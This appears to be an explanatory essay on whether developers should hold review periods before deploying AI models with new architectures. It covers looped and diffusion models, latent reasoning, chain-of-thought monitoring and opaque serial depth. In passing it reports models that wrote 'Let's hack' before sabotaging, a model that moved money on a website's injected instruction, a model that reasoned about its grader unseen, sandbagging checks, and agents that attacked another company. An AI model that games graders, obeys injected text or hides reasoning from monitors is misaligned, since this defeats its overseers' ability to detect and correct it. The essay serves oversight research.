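# Review periods before deploying new AI model architectures, and whether developers can be trusted to review themselves

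## What an architecture is, and what a review period would do

A review period is a fixed time that a developer sets aside to examine an AI model after it is ready and before it is deployed. Some researchers want developers to hold one whenever they build a model on a new architecture. They are most concerned about designs that let a model reason without writing its reasoning down, because developers now read the written reasoning to find out what a model is doing and why.

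A model's architecture is the whole computation it performs when it runs, including any loops or repeated steps, but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use the word in this broad sense in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a study of a Google DeepMind model. DiffusionGemma has the same underlying network as an ordinary model, Gemma 4, but Gemma 4 runs that network once for each piece of text it writes, while DiffusionGemma runs it repeatedly over a whole block of text. A narrower definition that covered only the network's layers would miss most of what is new in DiffusionGemma.

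### How a transformer reasons in writing

Nearly all frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available) are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of its input into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors up through a stack of layers, and at the top computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, it repeatedly draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again on the longer text.

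Reasoning models use the same procedure to write out their intermediate steps, which are called the chain of thought. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on model design, gives an example in a September 2026 article, where the problem is to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7.

For hard problems, a model has to write out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, attributes this to how information moves through the network. Within the stack, information moves only upward, from earlier layers to later ones. A layer can also use what the model computed for earlier tokens, but the result still ends up in a higher layer. A long enough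 chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore runs out of layers. To continue it, the model must carry an intermediate result back to the bottom of the stack. In an ordinary transformer, only the token it has just written goes back there, so the text serves as the model's working memory.

Korbak and colleagues also claim that people can by default understand what is in this working memory. This claim is less secure than the first, which follows from the design. It depends on the model continuing to use words as people do, which it tends to do because it learned language by predicting human writing. But nothing in the design stops it from giving words private meanings, and earlier experiments suggest that training which rewards only correct answers can make a model's text less legible.

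Even the first claim is narrower than it may seem. Only some of the reasoning for a hard task has to appear in writing, and that part could look harmless. A harmful act that takes little thought may leave no written trace. In such cases an overseer depends on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning when it does not have to, and that tendency could fade.

Developers still learn a lot from reading the text. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block, replace or investigate the response. The text can be surprisingly revealing. Developers mostly train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer and leaving the reasoning unscored, so the models are under less pressure to make their reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack"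 or "Let's sabotage" before doing so, and one that explained that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. Reasoning text has also helped researchers notice when a model had recognised that it was being tested.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell, from a model's reasoning and actions, what it is doing and why. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* treats it as a property of both the model and the monitor, since it depends on how informative the model's output is and how well the monitor can extract that information. Monitorability is never complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a small number of training episodes in which researchers found that the model's internal states contained reasoning about how a grader would score its work, and that none of this reasoning appeared in the written text.

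### Three designs that weaken the link

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its internal numerical states without writing it out. Every transformer does some of it between one token and the next. The designs below allow more, though how much more varies considerably.

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends each token's internal state through the same layers several times before it produces the next token. Raschka's simplest example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026. It runs its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of computation from 22 layers of stored weights. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. In a research model from 2025, the operator chooses the number of loops. That model has two initial layers, a core of four layers that repeats, and two final layers, so with 64 loops a token passes through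 260 layers.

All of these models can still write a chain of thought, and long enough reasoning must still pass through it. Looping increases how much a model can work out between two tokens, but there is still a limit. Raschka therefore doubts that looping hides much, even in GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that The Information reported to be looped, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. That view is fair for two passes, but it is less reassuring when the operator can increase the number of passes.

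Text diffusion models don't write words in order. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens, called the canvas, and revises the whole block repeatedly, usually 12 to 16 times and at most 48. Each pass hands the next one the current draft, which is readable, and a set of vectors that people can't read directly. A token near the end of the block can alter one near the beginning, so the order of the words no longer shows the order of the reasoning. The model can also consider several candidates for a position and keep only one, leaving no trace of the others in the finished text. Engels and colleagues judged DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4, but they attributed this to specific choices in its design and training and warned that later models might differ.

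Continuous latent reasoning goes furthest, because it removes words from the reasoning loop. In COCONUT, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, the model feeds the vector from the top of the stack directly back in at the bottom instead of converting it into a token. According to their abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, one such vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model searches them in parallel. This appeals to developers because turning a vector into a word discards most of what the vector held, a loss that Quanta Magazine (2025) likened to the definition a photograph loses when digitised.

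The full-bandwidth transformer, which researchers described in August 2026, is a mixed form that is easy to overlook. Its output looks like an ordinary chain of thought, but the model feeds both the chosen token and the vector behind it back to the bottom of the stack. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that it can therefore carry unreadable state across its whole context window, the text it can handle at once.

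Ordinary tokens count as readable for two reasons. The model learned to produce them by imitating human material, and training does not adjust them, as it adjusts internal numbers, in small steps towards whatever most helps the next layer. Neither reason applies to a vector that the model feeds back to itself. Looped models and models that feed vectors back also differ greatly in opaque serial depth, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines as the longest computation that bypasses readable text. Looping increases this depth by a fixed factor, while feeding vectors back makes it grow with the length of the whole text.

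### The working parts of a review period

Anyone who wants a developer to pause and study such a model has to specify what triggers the review, what the reviewers examine, how long the review lasts, and who decides at the end.

Anthropic ran a very short review period in February 2026 that had all four parts. The trigger was a jump in capability that staff noticed while Claude Mythos Preview was still in training. For the examination, a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities, measured how well it could reason without writing its reasoning down, replayed a week of real internal coding requests, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. The time limit was 24 hours, during which only a small testing group could use the model.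 At the end, research leadership considered a single recommendation and lifted the block. The review missed the most worrying behaviour Anthropic later saw in this model, which came to light only in monitored use.

A change in the model's design would trigger this kind of review, whether or not the model had become more capable. Sheffield and colleagues argue that a developer can judge before training begins whether the design has changed, based on the architecture, the training plan and how it intends to run the model.

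Several neighbouring practices share some of these parts. A safety evaluation may involve the same tests with no time set aside for them. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Korbak and colleagues also don't propose a set period. They suggest that a developer consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and document the decision if it deploys the model. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research comes closer to a review period in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It wants outside experts to review a company's evidence about every six months, and possibly whenever a new architecture greatly increases the computation that bypasses readable text. The proposal therefore includes a trigger and an examiner, but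 it doesn't require the company to hold the model back while the experts work.

A licence requirement specifies the last of the four parts and may leave the others unspecified. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, however long that takes. A review period, by contrast, can end with the developer's own decision or because the time is up. A legislature could combine the two by making a minimum review period a condition of the licence.

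In a staged release, the developer controls who gets the model first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes one that began with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. Early users may well find faults that no laboratory test would, but by then the model is in use on real systems. Staging also does little for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

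### Which deployment, and by whose choice

"Before deployment" can mean before a developer starts using a system internally or before it releases the system to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. A system deployed this way does useful work, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. If the worry is that a model will act against its overseers, the risk begins with internal use.

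The gap between internal availability and public release can be long. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). By the time of a review just before that release, the company's staff could already have been using the model for half a year.

A review rule tied to general release would miss models that are never released to the public, such as Mythos Preview. Anthropic placed its 24-hour window before internal use of the model, which began on 24 February 2026. It gave a limited set of partners access on 7 April and decided against a general release. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the first model of that class to reach the general public was a different one, Fable 5, in June.

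Lawmakers have not settled on whether rules should apply from internal use or only from external release. Kwon and Casper found that enforcement of the proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would begin only when a company releases a system externally. California's SB 53 covers internal use but leaves key terms undefined. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use.

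A review can also be either voluntary or required by an outside body that can enforce it. Anthropic's 24-hour window was voluntary, and although the company has said it will repeat the exercise, it could change its mind. Either kind of review can be done by the developer or by outsiders. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification. Under Redwood's proposal, outsiders would examine the evidence, but only with the company's agreement.

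The choice between voluntary and mandatory review depends partly on what developers would give up. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, uses the term "monitorability tax" for the performance or money a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. If latent reasoning delivers similar results more cheaply, a developer whose models reason in readable text may lose business to one whose models do not, even when both would prefer that everyone used readable text. A developer that reviews itself bears the losses from waiting alone, while a requirement would impose similar losses on its competitors.

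## The case for a separate wait when the architecture is new

Developers already test a model more closely when it becomes more capable, so a separate wait for a new architecture needs its own justification. The case for one rests on four claims. Safety evidence from one architecture may not hold for another. A developer that switches architectures will find it hard to switch back. Study before release yields information that would be harder to get afterwards. Finally, a new design might displace written reasoning, which is worth keeping. Each claim has some merit, but they do not all support the same kind of wait.

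### Whether the old evidence still applies

Much of the evidence that developers offer for a model's safety depends on its chain of thought. According to a contributor to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is slang for reasoning in internal states), the central argument of developers' risk reports is that a current model attempting sophisticated sabotage would have to work out the details in writing, and a monitor would catch it. This assumes that hard reasoning must pass through text. If a new architecture can do that reasoning in internal states, a long record of clean monitoring results is much weaker evidence of safety. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that this kind of oversight would collapse with a shift to latent architectures unless other methods could provide similar insight.

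Raschka objects that looping is only the reuse of layers. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger ordinary model, and he cites the move from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol as an example. On this view, the amount of computation between tokens matters, rather than the label "looped".

He is right about the label, but the comparison with ordinary scaling is less convincing because ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that open models have barely become deeper in recent years, and they estimate that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of normal growth. A developer's old evidence loses its value gradually under ordinary scaling but all at once with looping.

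In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The statement rules out the extreme designs, but outsiders can't tell from it how much deeper Astra is than the model just before it, which is the comparison they need.

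Experiments haven't settled the matter yet. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) claims to be the first systematic test of whether more loops make a model harder to monitor, and its researchers knew of only one open model family, Ouro, that reasons well and lets them vary the number of loops. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared written with latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering, and found that latent reasoning was not necessarily less monitorable. The result depended on the task and the monitor. That is encouraging for latent reasoning, but it also supports the claim that evidence may not carry over from one design to another, so a developer has to check again for each new design.

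### How hard it is to go back

A developer can measure how monitorable a new model is only after paying to train it. One contributor to the neuralese discussion points out that abandoning the architecture would mean paying for another training run, and expects companies to try a half-measure instead, such as a little extra fine-tuning.

The damage could also appear slowly. A new design might leave the first model about as monitorable as its predecessor but make unwritten reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next. Researchers would then need several generations to notice, and by then the company might depend on the design. In a post reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the researcher Alex Mallen adds that agents may come to communicate with each other in internal states because it is more efficient. Going back to language would then be very difficult.

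Another contributor to the neuralese discussion takes the opposite view, that it is easier to get a technique withdrawn once there is clear evidence of harm. That is surely true, but it helps only if the evidence arrives in time.

A mild version of a new design may do no harm. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that losing readable reasoning would be a major tragedy, but he is not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (2026), Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reports that several experts he interviewed mainly feared that OpenAI would make the technique normal and that other companies would take it further. They were less worried about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might not stop there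 even if OpenAI did.

This slide is plausible but not automatic. Looping was public knowledge before Astra, so OpenAI's example encourages rivals more than it informs them. Engineers have also found little benefit so far in adding more passes. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, the small looped model described earlier, got the best trade-off from two passes; more passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) likewise found that two loops gave a better return than four when training compute was limited. A frontier developer with more money and different methods might get different results.

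Kokotajlo's point also does little to justify one company waiting alone. If the danger is that rivals will go further, OpenAI could hold Astra back for a month without changing what those rivals do. Kokotajlo himself asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

The difficulty of reversal is also a reason to examine a design before the expensive training run. Redwood Research wants companies to report on internal prototypes partly because stopping an unmonitorable design is cheaper early in research. A wait between readiness and deployment comes after most of that money has been spent, but it can still keep customers and staff from building their work around the model before anyone has studied it.

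### What a developer learns by waiting

Real use reveals things that laboratory tests miss, such as the behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic's 24-hour review did not find. A developer could reasonably conclude that it would learn more from a month with a few closely watched customers than from another month of tests.

A developer can learn from an incident during a limited release only if it can work out what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation, wrote that the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and that latent reasoning, which is not written out, would have greatly undermined their work. A limited release is therefore least informative for models that use latent reasoning, even though they are the designs that most need study.

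Laboratory tests can also measure how often the monitor detects misbehavior, because examiners can instruct or train a model to misbehave and then count the cases the monitor catches. Once real customers are using the model, nobody knows how many cases the monitor has missed.

Such tests take time, and developers don't always allow enough. The UK AI Security Institute did not complete its tests of how well monitors could oversee Astra when it acted as an agent, and the system card notes that limited testing time restricted the depth of its analysis. Waiting longer would be an easy way to get such information, but it would help less with the slow decline described above, which might not show in any single model.

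The case for learning through release is weakest for open-weight models, because the developer can't act on what it learns by withdrawing the downloaded copies, adding a monitor to them or reducing their number of loops. Anyone who downloads a model like Ouro can choose how many loops it runs, even if the developer limits the number in its own use.

Even here, the size of the model matters. Researchers could study how looping affects monitorability because ByteDance had released Ouro openly. Small open models let outsiders experiment at little risk, and delaying them would slow the research that a review needs. The developer of a powerful open-weight model could first run a limited trial on its own servers, but publishing the weights would still be a separate and final step. The argument for waiting before that step is much stronger.

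### Whether written reasoning is worth protecting

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

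A common objection is that written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper on monitorability, thinks people overstate this. In a recorded talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, he says too many experiments use tasks that the model could do without writing anything, so the text may play no part in reaching the answer. He cites work from Google DeepMind and the AI evaluator METR that suggests faithfulness increases with task difficulty. This is a good reply for tasks that are hard enough, but there will be fewer of those as models get better at reasoning without writing.

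Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objects to the whole strategy because he expects readable reasoning to break eventually and considers it unsound to coordinate the industry around something so brittle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break a useful tool early, with no long-term replacement. Shavit has the better argument about a review period, since a wait of some weeks only requires readable reasoning to be useful now. Achiam's warning applies more to what happens after the review, if a developer treats a good monitorability result as proof that the model is safe.

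### If monitoring gets harder anyway

A more awkward objection comes from Pachocki (2026), who wants to preserve monitoring but, in *An Alien Mind*, expects it to weaken for three reasons unrelated to architecture. First, models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, make models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

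Astra may be an example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence and not to the architecture, but *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for the trend in earlier models to explain. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Outsiders don't have enough information to tell which explanation is right.

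If OpenAI is right, a trigger tied only to architecture would miss most of the decline in monitorability so far, because a conventional model with the same training would have become almost as hard to monitor. The trigger would still catch a sudden change to a design that no longer needs text to solve hard problems. In his talk, Korbak lists four ways monitorability could disappear and calls a move to such architectures "probably most worrying". His view is compatible with Pachocki's, because monitoring can erode gradually under the present design and then fail abruptly under a new one.

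Pachocki's third reason is that models can already do more between tokens, and looping adds to that. The more monitoring has already weakened, the less further weakening a developer can safely accept from a new design.

A developer could cover both by also starting a review whenever measured monitorability falls, whatever the cause. The proposal that opened the neuralese discussion relies on test results alone. Companies would use a model internally only if it failed to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers had done their best to help it succeed. One reply was that a company would run these tests after training the model, when it badly wants to use it, so staff would argue over the methods and usually decide to deploy. The tests also cover only the misbehaviour that someone thought to look for. The same contributor suggested combining the tests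 with a commitment on architecture, which seems right, since a company can apply the commitment before training and the tests only afterwards.

### What waiting costs

The most obvious drawback is lost efficiency, but the public figures are misleading. Kahn wrote that studies had shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He did not name the studies, and the technical literature reports very different results. Each extra loop requires more arithmetic. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports that its looped model, with three to nine loops, needed 2.49 to 7.05 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same size, both in training and in use. *UpLoop* (2026) also notes that looping increases the computation needed to train on the same amount of text.

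Looping reduces the number of weights a model has to store. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared looped models with an ordinary model of the same width and effective depth. Models that ran their shared block two, four or eight times had about 39%, 59% and 69% fewer parameters, respectively, but did slightly more arithmetic. Fortune's figure may have started as a parameter reduction of this kind, though the ranges do not match and no source confirms it.

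To keep computation equal, researchers have to shrink the looped model elsewhere. In one example from *SMELT* (2026), a 12-layer model runs its middle six layers twice, for 18 layer passes in all. The researchers cut the length of its internal vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056 to compensate.

Looping looks better against a larger ordinary model. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), researchers converted a 1.7-billion-parameter model into a looped one. With two passes, it took 22% less computation to run than the 4-billion-parameter model they chose for comparison. But a looped model they built from scratch took about 1.4 times as much computation per token to train as an ordinary model that needs similar computation to run. *How to Loop Your Transformer* found that extra distinct layers generally beat loops when training compute is limited but memory is not, although at some sizes a second loop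 helped more than extra training text. Some designs might save more computation in use by letting easy tokens exit after one pass.

On this evidence, a developer that delays a looped model gives up a large saving in memory, and perhaps a modest one in computation, during the delay. OpenAI has not published its own figures, which could show larger savings. Hidden reasoning may also be commercially attractive because it makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by training on its output.

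Delay can also harm the public. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. He sees only a short time to use the best models to secure critical computer systems, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument is about capability, so it counts against an architecture review only if the new design makes the model a better defender than a conventional design would. A developer could give defenders early access during the wait, but it would then be deploying a model it had not finished studying.

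The remaining drawback is that a developer who waits loses ground to those who don't, which is part of the monitorability tax. How much ground it loses depends on how long it waits and how many competitors also wait. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, predicts that monitorability will soon limit how fast responsible developers can go. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that it will limit irresponsible developers too, because customers won't want a system that nobody can check. That might happen, but perhaps only after a serious accident, and a developer that is losing customers now can't count on it.

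### Designing models that are easier to monitor

Developers could avoid some of this conflict by building monitoring into the architecture. One modest option is to train a latent-reasoning model together with a decoder that turns the model's internal states into text. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes a more thorough redesign that doesn't depend on the model's words.

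They would divide the model into parts with known specialities. A general "commander" would process the input and plan, and a router would then send each token to a general module or to a specialist in a subject such as virology or hacking. Shared final layers would produce the output. During training, the developer would label the data by subject, train the matching specialists on it, and limit what the other parts could learn.

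The monitor would watch which parts the model uses. Using virology alone might be harmless, but using it together with the parts that handle deception and long-term planning would be a reason to investigate or to switch the specialist off. Watts and Sokol expect a model to have trouble hiding this combination, because it would need those parts to do the work well.

Keeping a model's abilities in separate compartments is expected to reduce performance by a tolerable amount, since a similar method reduced it by about 6%. Having a language model read the chain of thought adds 20% to running costs in some cases. But in a compartmentalized design, dangerous knowledge might leak into the shared layers, or the model might combine harmless skills into something dangerous. Later training could also move abilities out of their compartments. Developers would probably have to adopt the design from the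 start of training, because adding it to an existing model is likely to work less well.

Watts and Sokol propose five experiments but have not yet run any. One would test whether the monitor can detect the use of a skill when the model writes no reasoning, and another would test whether removing a module removes the skill. Their design cannot replace a review period until someone has run these experiments on a large model. A model built this way would itself have a new architecture, so its developer would need time to find out whether skills stay confined to their modules.

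## Deciding which architectures are new enough to review

The compartmentalised model that Watts and Sokol propose would clearly be new. Most changes are harder to classify, because developers alter something in nearly every release. Among recent open-weight models, Kimi-K3 has an unusual form of attention (the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalising calculation many times in every layer. A rule requiring review of anything "new" would cover both. Before long, developers would treat the reviews as paperwork or argue that their latest change was too minor to count. The same rule could miss a developer that doubled the number of loops in an already released model, since the developer could say the network hadn't changed.

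A workable trigger needs a quantity that someone can calculate, and it should rise when a model gains room to reason without writing.

### Counting the steps between readable points

The best-developed candidate measure is opaque serial depth, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defined in March 2026 in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat everything a model does between prompt and answer as one large circuit of connected gates. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and passes on the result. If a model feeds its output back in as input, the circuit contains one copy of the network for each pass, joined end to end. The researchers mark the nodes in the circuit that people can interpret, which in an ordinary transformer are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest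 path between two marked nodes that doesn't pass through any other marked node.

Parallel calculations don't lengthen the path, so the measure identifies the long chains of dependent steps that overseers most want to see in writing. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers disagree about what a layer is, especially in unusual designs.

A very small network shows how to count depth. It has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights in parallel (one step), adds the results (two steps, because a gate can add only two numbers at a time) and applies the function (one step). The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is therefore 2 + 4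 + 3 = 9.

Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit that gives the same results. This definition excludes absurdly large circuits, because a big enough lookup table could replace any calculation. Nobody can find that shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers construct one that works and use its depth as an upper bound.

For a standard transformer, the bound grows as O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the text, D is the length of the vectors, and O means "up to a constant factor". The logarithms appear because numbers can be added in pairs, so summing a thousand of them takes only ten rounds. Longer texts and wider vectors therefore add little to the bound, which rises in direct proportion to the number of layers. The bound grows very differently in other designs.

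| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that passes a state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning with N unwritten steps | L × N × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | no limit in these terms |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. At the longest text each model accepts, the bounds are 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Text length has little effect on the bounds; for the smallest model, going from one token to the full 32,768 adds only 120 steps.

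They also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, before the model is trained. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones calculated by hand. They used it to examine a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks (experts), so a developer can add experts without adding depth. The program gave 4,096 for a model with 11 billion active parameters (those it uses for any one token), against 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. But the Gemma had more layers (48 against 28), and its bound was for a much longer text (about 128,000 tokens against 512). Scaling the Gemma figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that mixture-of-experts models are shallower for their size, though that is plausible.

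### Deciding what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which nodes someone marks as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer some advice but leave that choice to the user, so a developer could lower its figure by marking more nodes. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research fix the choice in advance. In their version, NLS depth, a path ends only at a node "rooted" in natural language.

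To qualify, a node must have learned in pretraining to produce material that people understand, such as prose, code, images or audio. The developer must not later add other kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens. The developer also must not train the model to encode other kinds of data in familiar tokens, or treat the tokens as adjustable numbers and tune them through later layers.

The rule against codes closes a loophole. Researchers can already train a system to translate a model's internal states into text and back. A developer could put such a translator between two reasoning steps and claim that its model thinks in English, even though the text only encodes the internal state.

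Ordinary training after pretraining never changes NLS depth, even if it makes the chain of thought garbled. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. They also considered requiring that the reasoning stay legible, or that the model perform as well after someone rewords its reasoning. Nobody can check either condition until the model exists, and requiring legibility would encourage developers to train the model to write clean-looking reasoning, which could make that reasoning less honest. The drawback of their choice is that a model writing gibberish can have the same depth as one writing plain English.

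Text diffusion is also a difficult case. A diffusion model that passes only draft text from step to step has low NLS depth, while DiffusionGemma, which also passes vectors, has high NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even text-only diffusion will be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. They suggest that a stricter definition could limit how many tokens a model may produce at once.

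Their worked example is the smallest Gemma 3 model. They allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often do several operations. The model has 26 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. The attention part of these layers takes 45 steps: 10 to prepare the vectors used to match tokens, 9 to compare them, 2 to scale the results, 11 to combine information from the matched tokens, 10 to pass it on and 3 for final adjustments. The feed-forward part takes 28, for a total of 73 steps per layer. In the other four layers, attention covers the whole text and needs six more steps of addition, for a total of 79. Choosing the output token takes another 32. The total for the model is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954 steps.

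Google DeepMind's bound for the same model was 4,490. The two bounds differ only because of the permitted gates and the effort that went into finding a shallow circuit. A threshold such as 5,000 would therefore mean little unless the rule also specified how to calculate depth. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated the same way. Jakub Pachocki gave a multiple when he said that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4, but GPT-4's architecture is also secret, and he did not explain in that statement how OpenAI measured depth.

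Nobody has proposed an exact threshold, though Redwood Research suggests a review when depth is "significantly increased". A threshold could be based on how fast depth ordinarily grows. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Under the usual scaling rules, that number grows as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as the eighth root of compute. If compute increases fivefold each year, depth increases by about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. A threshold of 1.5 times the depth of a fixed reference model would allow about two years of ordinary growth before requiring a review, but a full switch to latent reasoning would require one immediately.

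It would also raise some false alarms. The repeated normalisation in DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds about 12,200 steps to its depth, a large increase given that Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model above 17,000 in total. Each calculation works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. They consider counting these steps a flaw in their definition, and a developer could easily explain the steps to a reviewer. Kimi-K3 is less clearly a false alarm, because its attention mechanism does deepen the model. They find that somewhat concerning, though less so than if the developer had reached the same depth by stacking layers.

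### When the operator can add loops

A model that runs its 32 layers twice has about the same depth as a model that runs 64 layers once. The looped model is, if anything, more limited, because a 64-layer model could do everything it does by having two identical halves. A review trigger based on looping alone would single out the more limited design.

The operator may later be able to make the looped model much deeper just by changing a setting, while making the 64-layer model much deeper requires the developer to change the network and train it further.

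Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, showed this with Huginn, the research model with an adjustable number of loops described earlier. During training they drew the number of loops at random, with an average of 32. Most draws were below that, and a few were far above it. To save memory, they adjusted the weights using only the last eight loops of each run. The finished model could run at different depths without further training. On a set of school mathematics problems, with worked examples in the prompt, it solved none with one loop and about 42% with 32 loops under lenient marking. A version with averaged weights reached 47% with 64 loops, at almost twice the depth of the 32-loop model, though some of that gain may have come from the averaging.

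A review of Huginn at 32 loops would not have covered its later use at 64. Sheffield and colleagues think the most important figure to track is the greatest depth in actual use, and that the greatest depth at which the model still performs well could also be informative. The second figure seems a better trigger for review, because the first can change the day after the review ends. If a developer has a good reason to use the first figure, it should at least have to start a new review before increasing the depth.

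Extra loops slow a model down and can use more memory, which discourages developers from adding them. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop is another full pass through the shared layers, so the time per token grows with the number of loops, as does memory use in a standard set-up. Greater depth also does not prove that a model does more hidden reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn's internal states during arithmetic and found little evidence of structured hidden reasoning, and the model did much better when it wrote out its steps. Huginn was a small academic model, and the result does not rule out hidden reasoning, but it does mean that depth should be treated as an upper limit on hidden reasoning, which a given model may fall far below.

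The memory problem has a solution that raises the ceiling considerably. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and uses them to process later tokens. A looped model normally needs a separate set of these results for every loop. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could instead reuse a few cache slots, and that it did no worse on a conversation test with only four.

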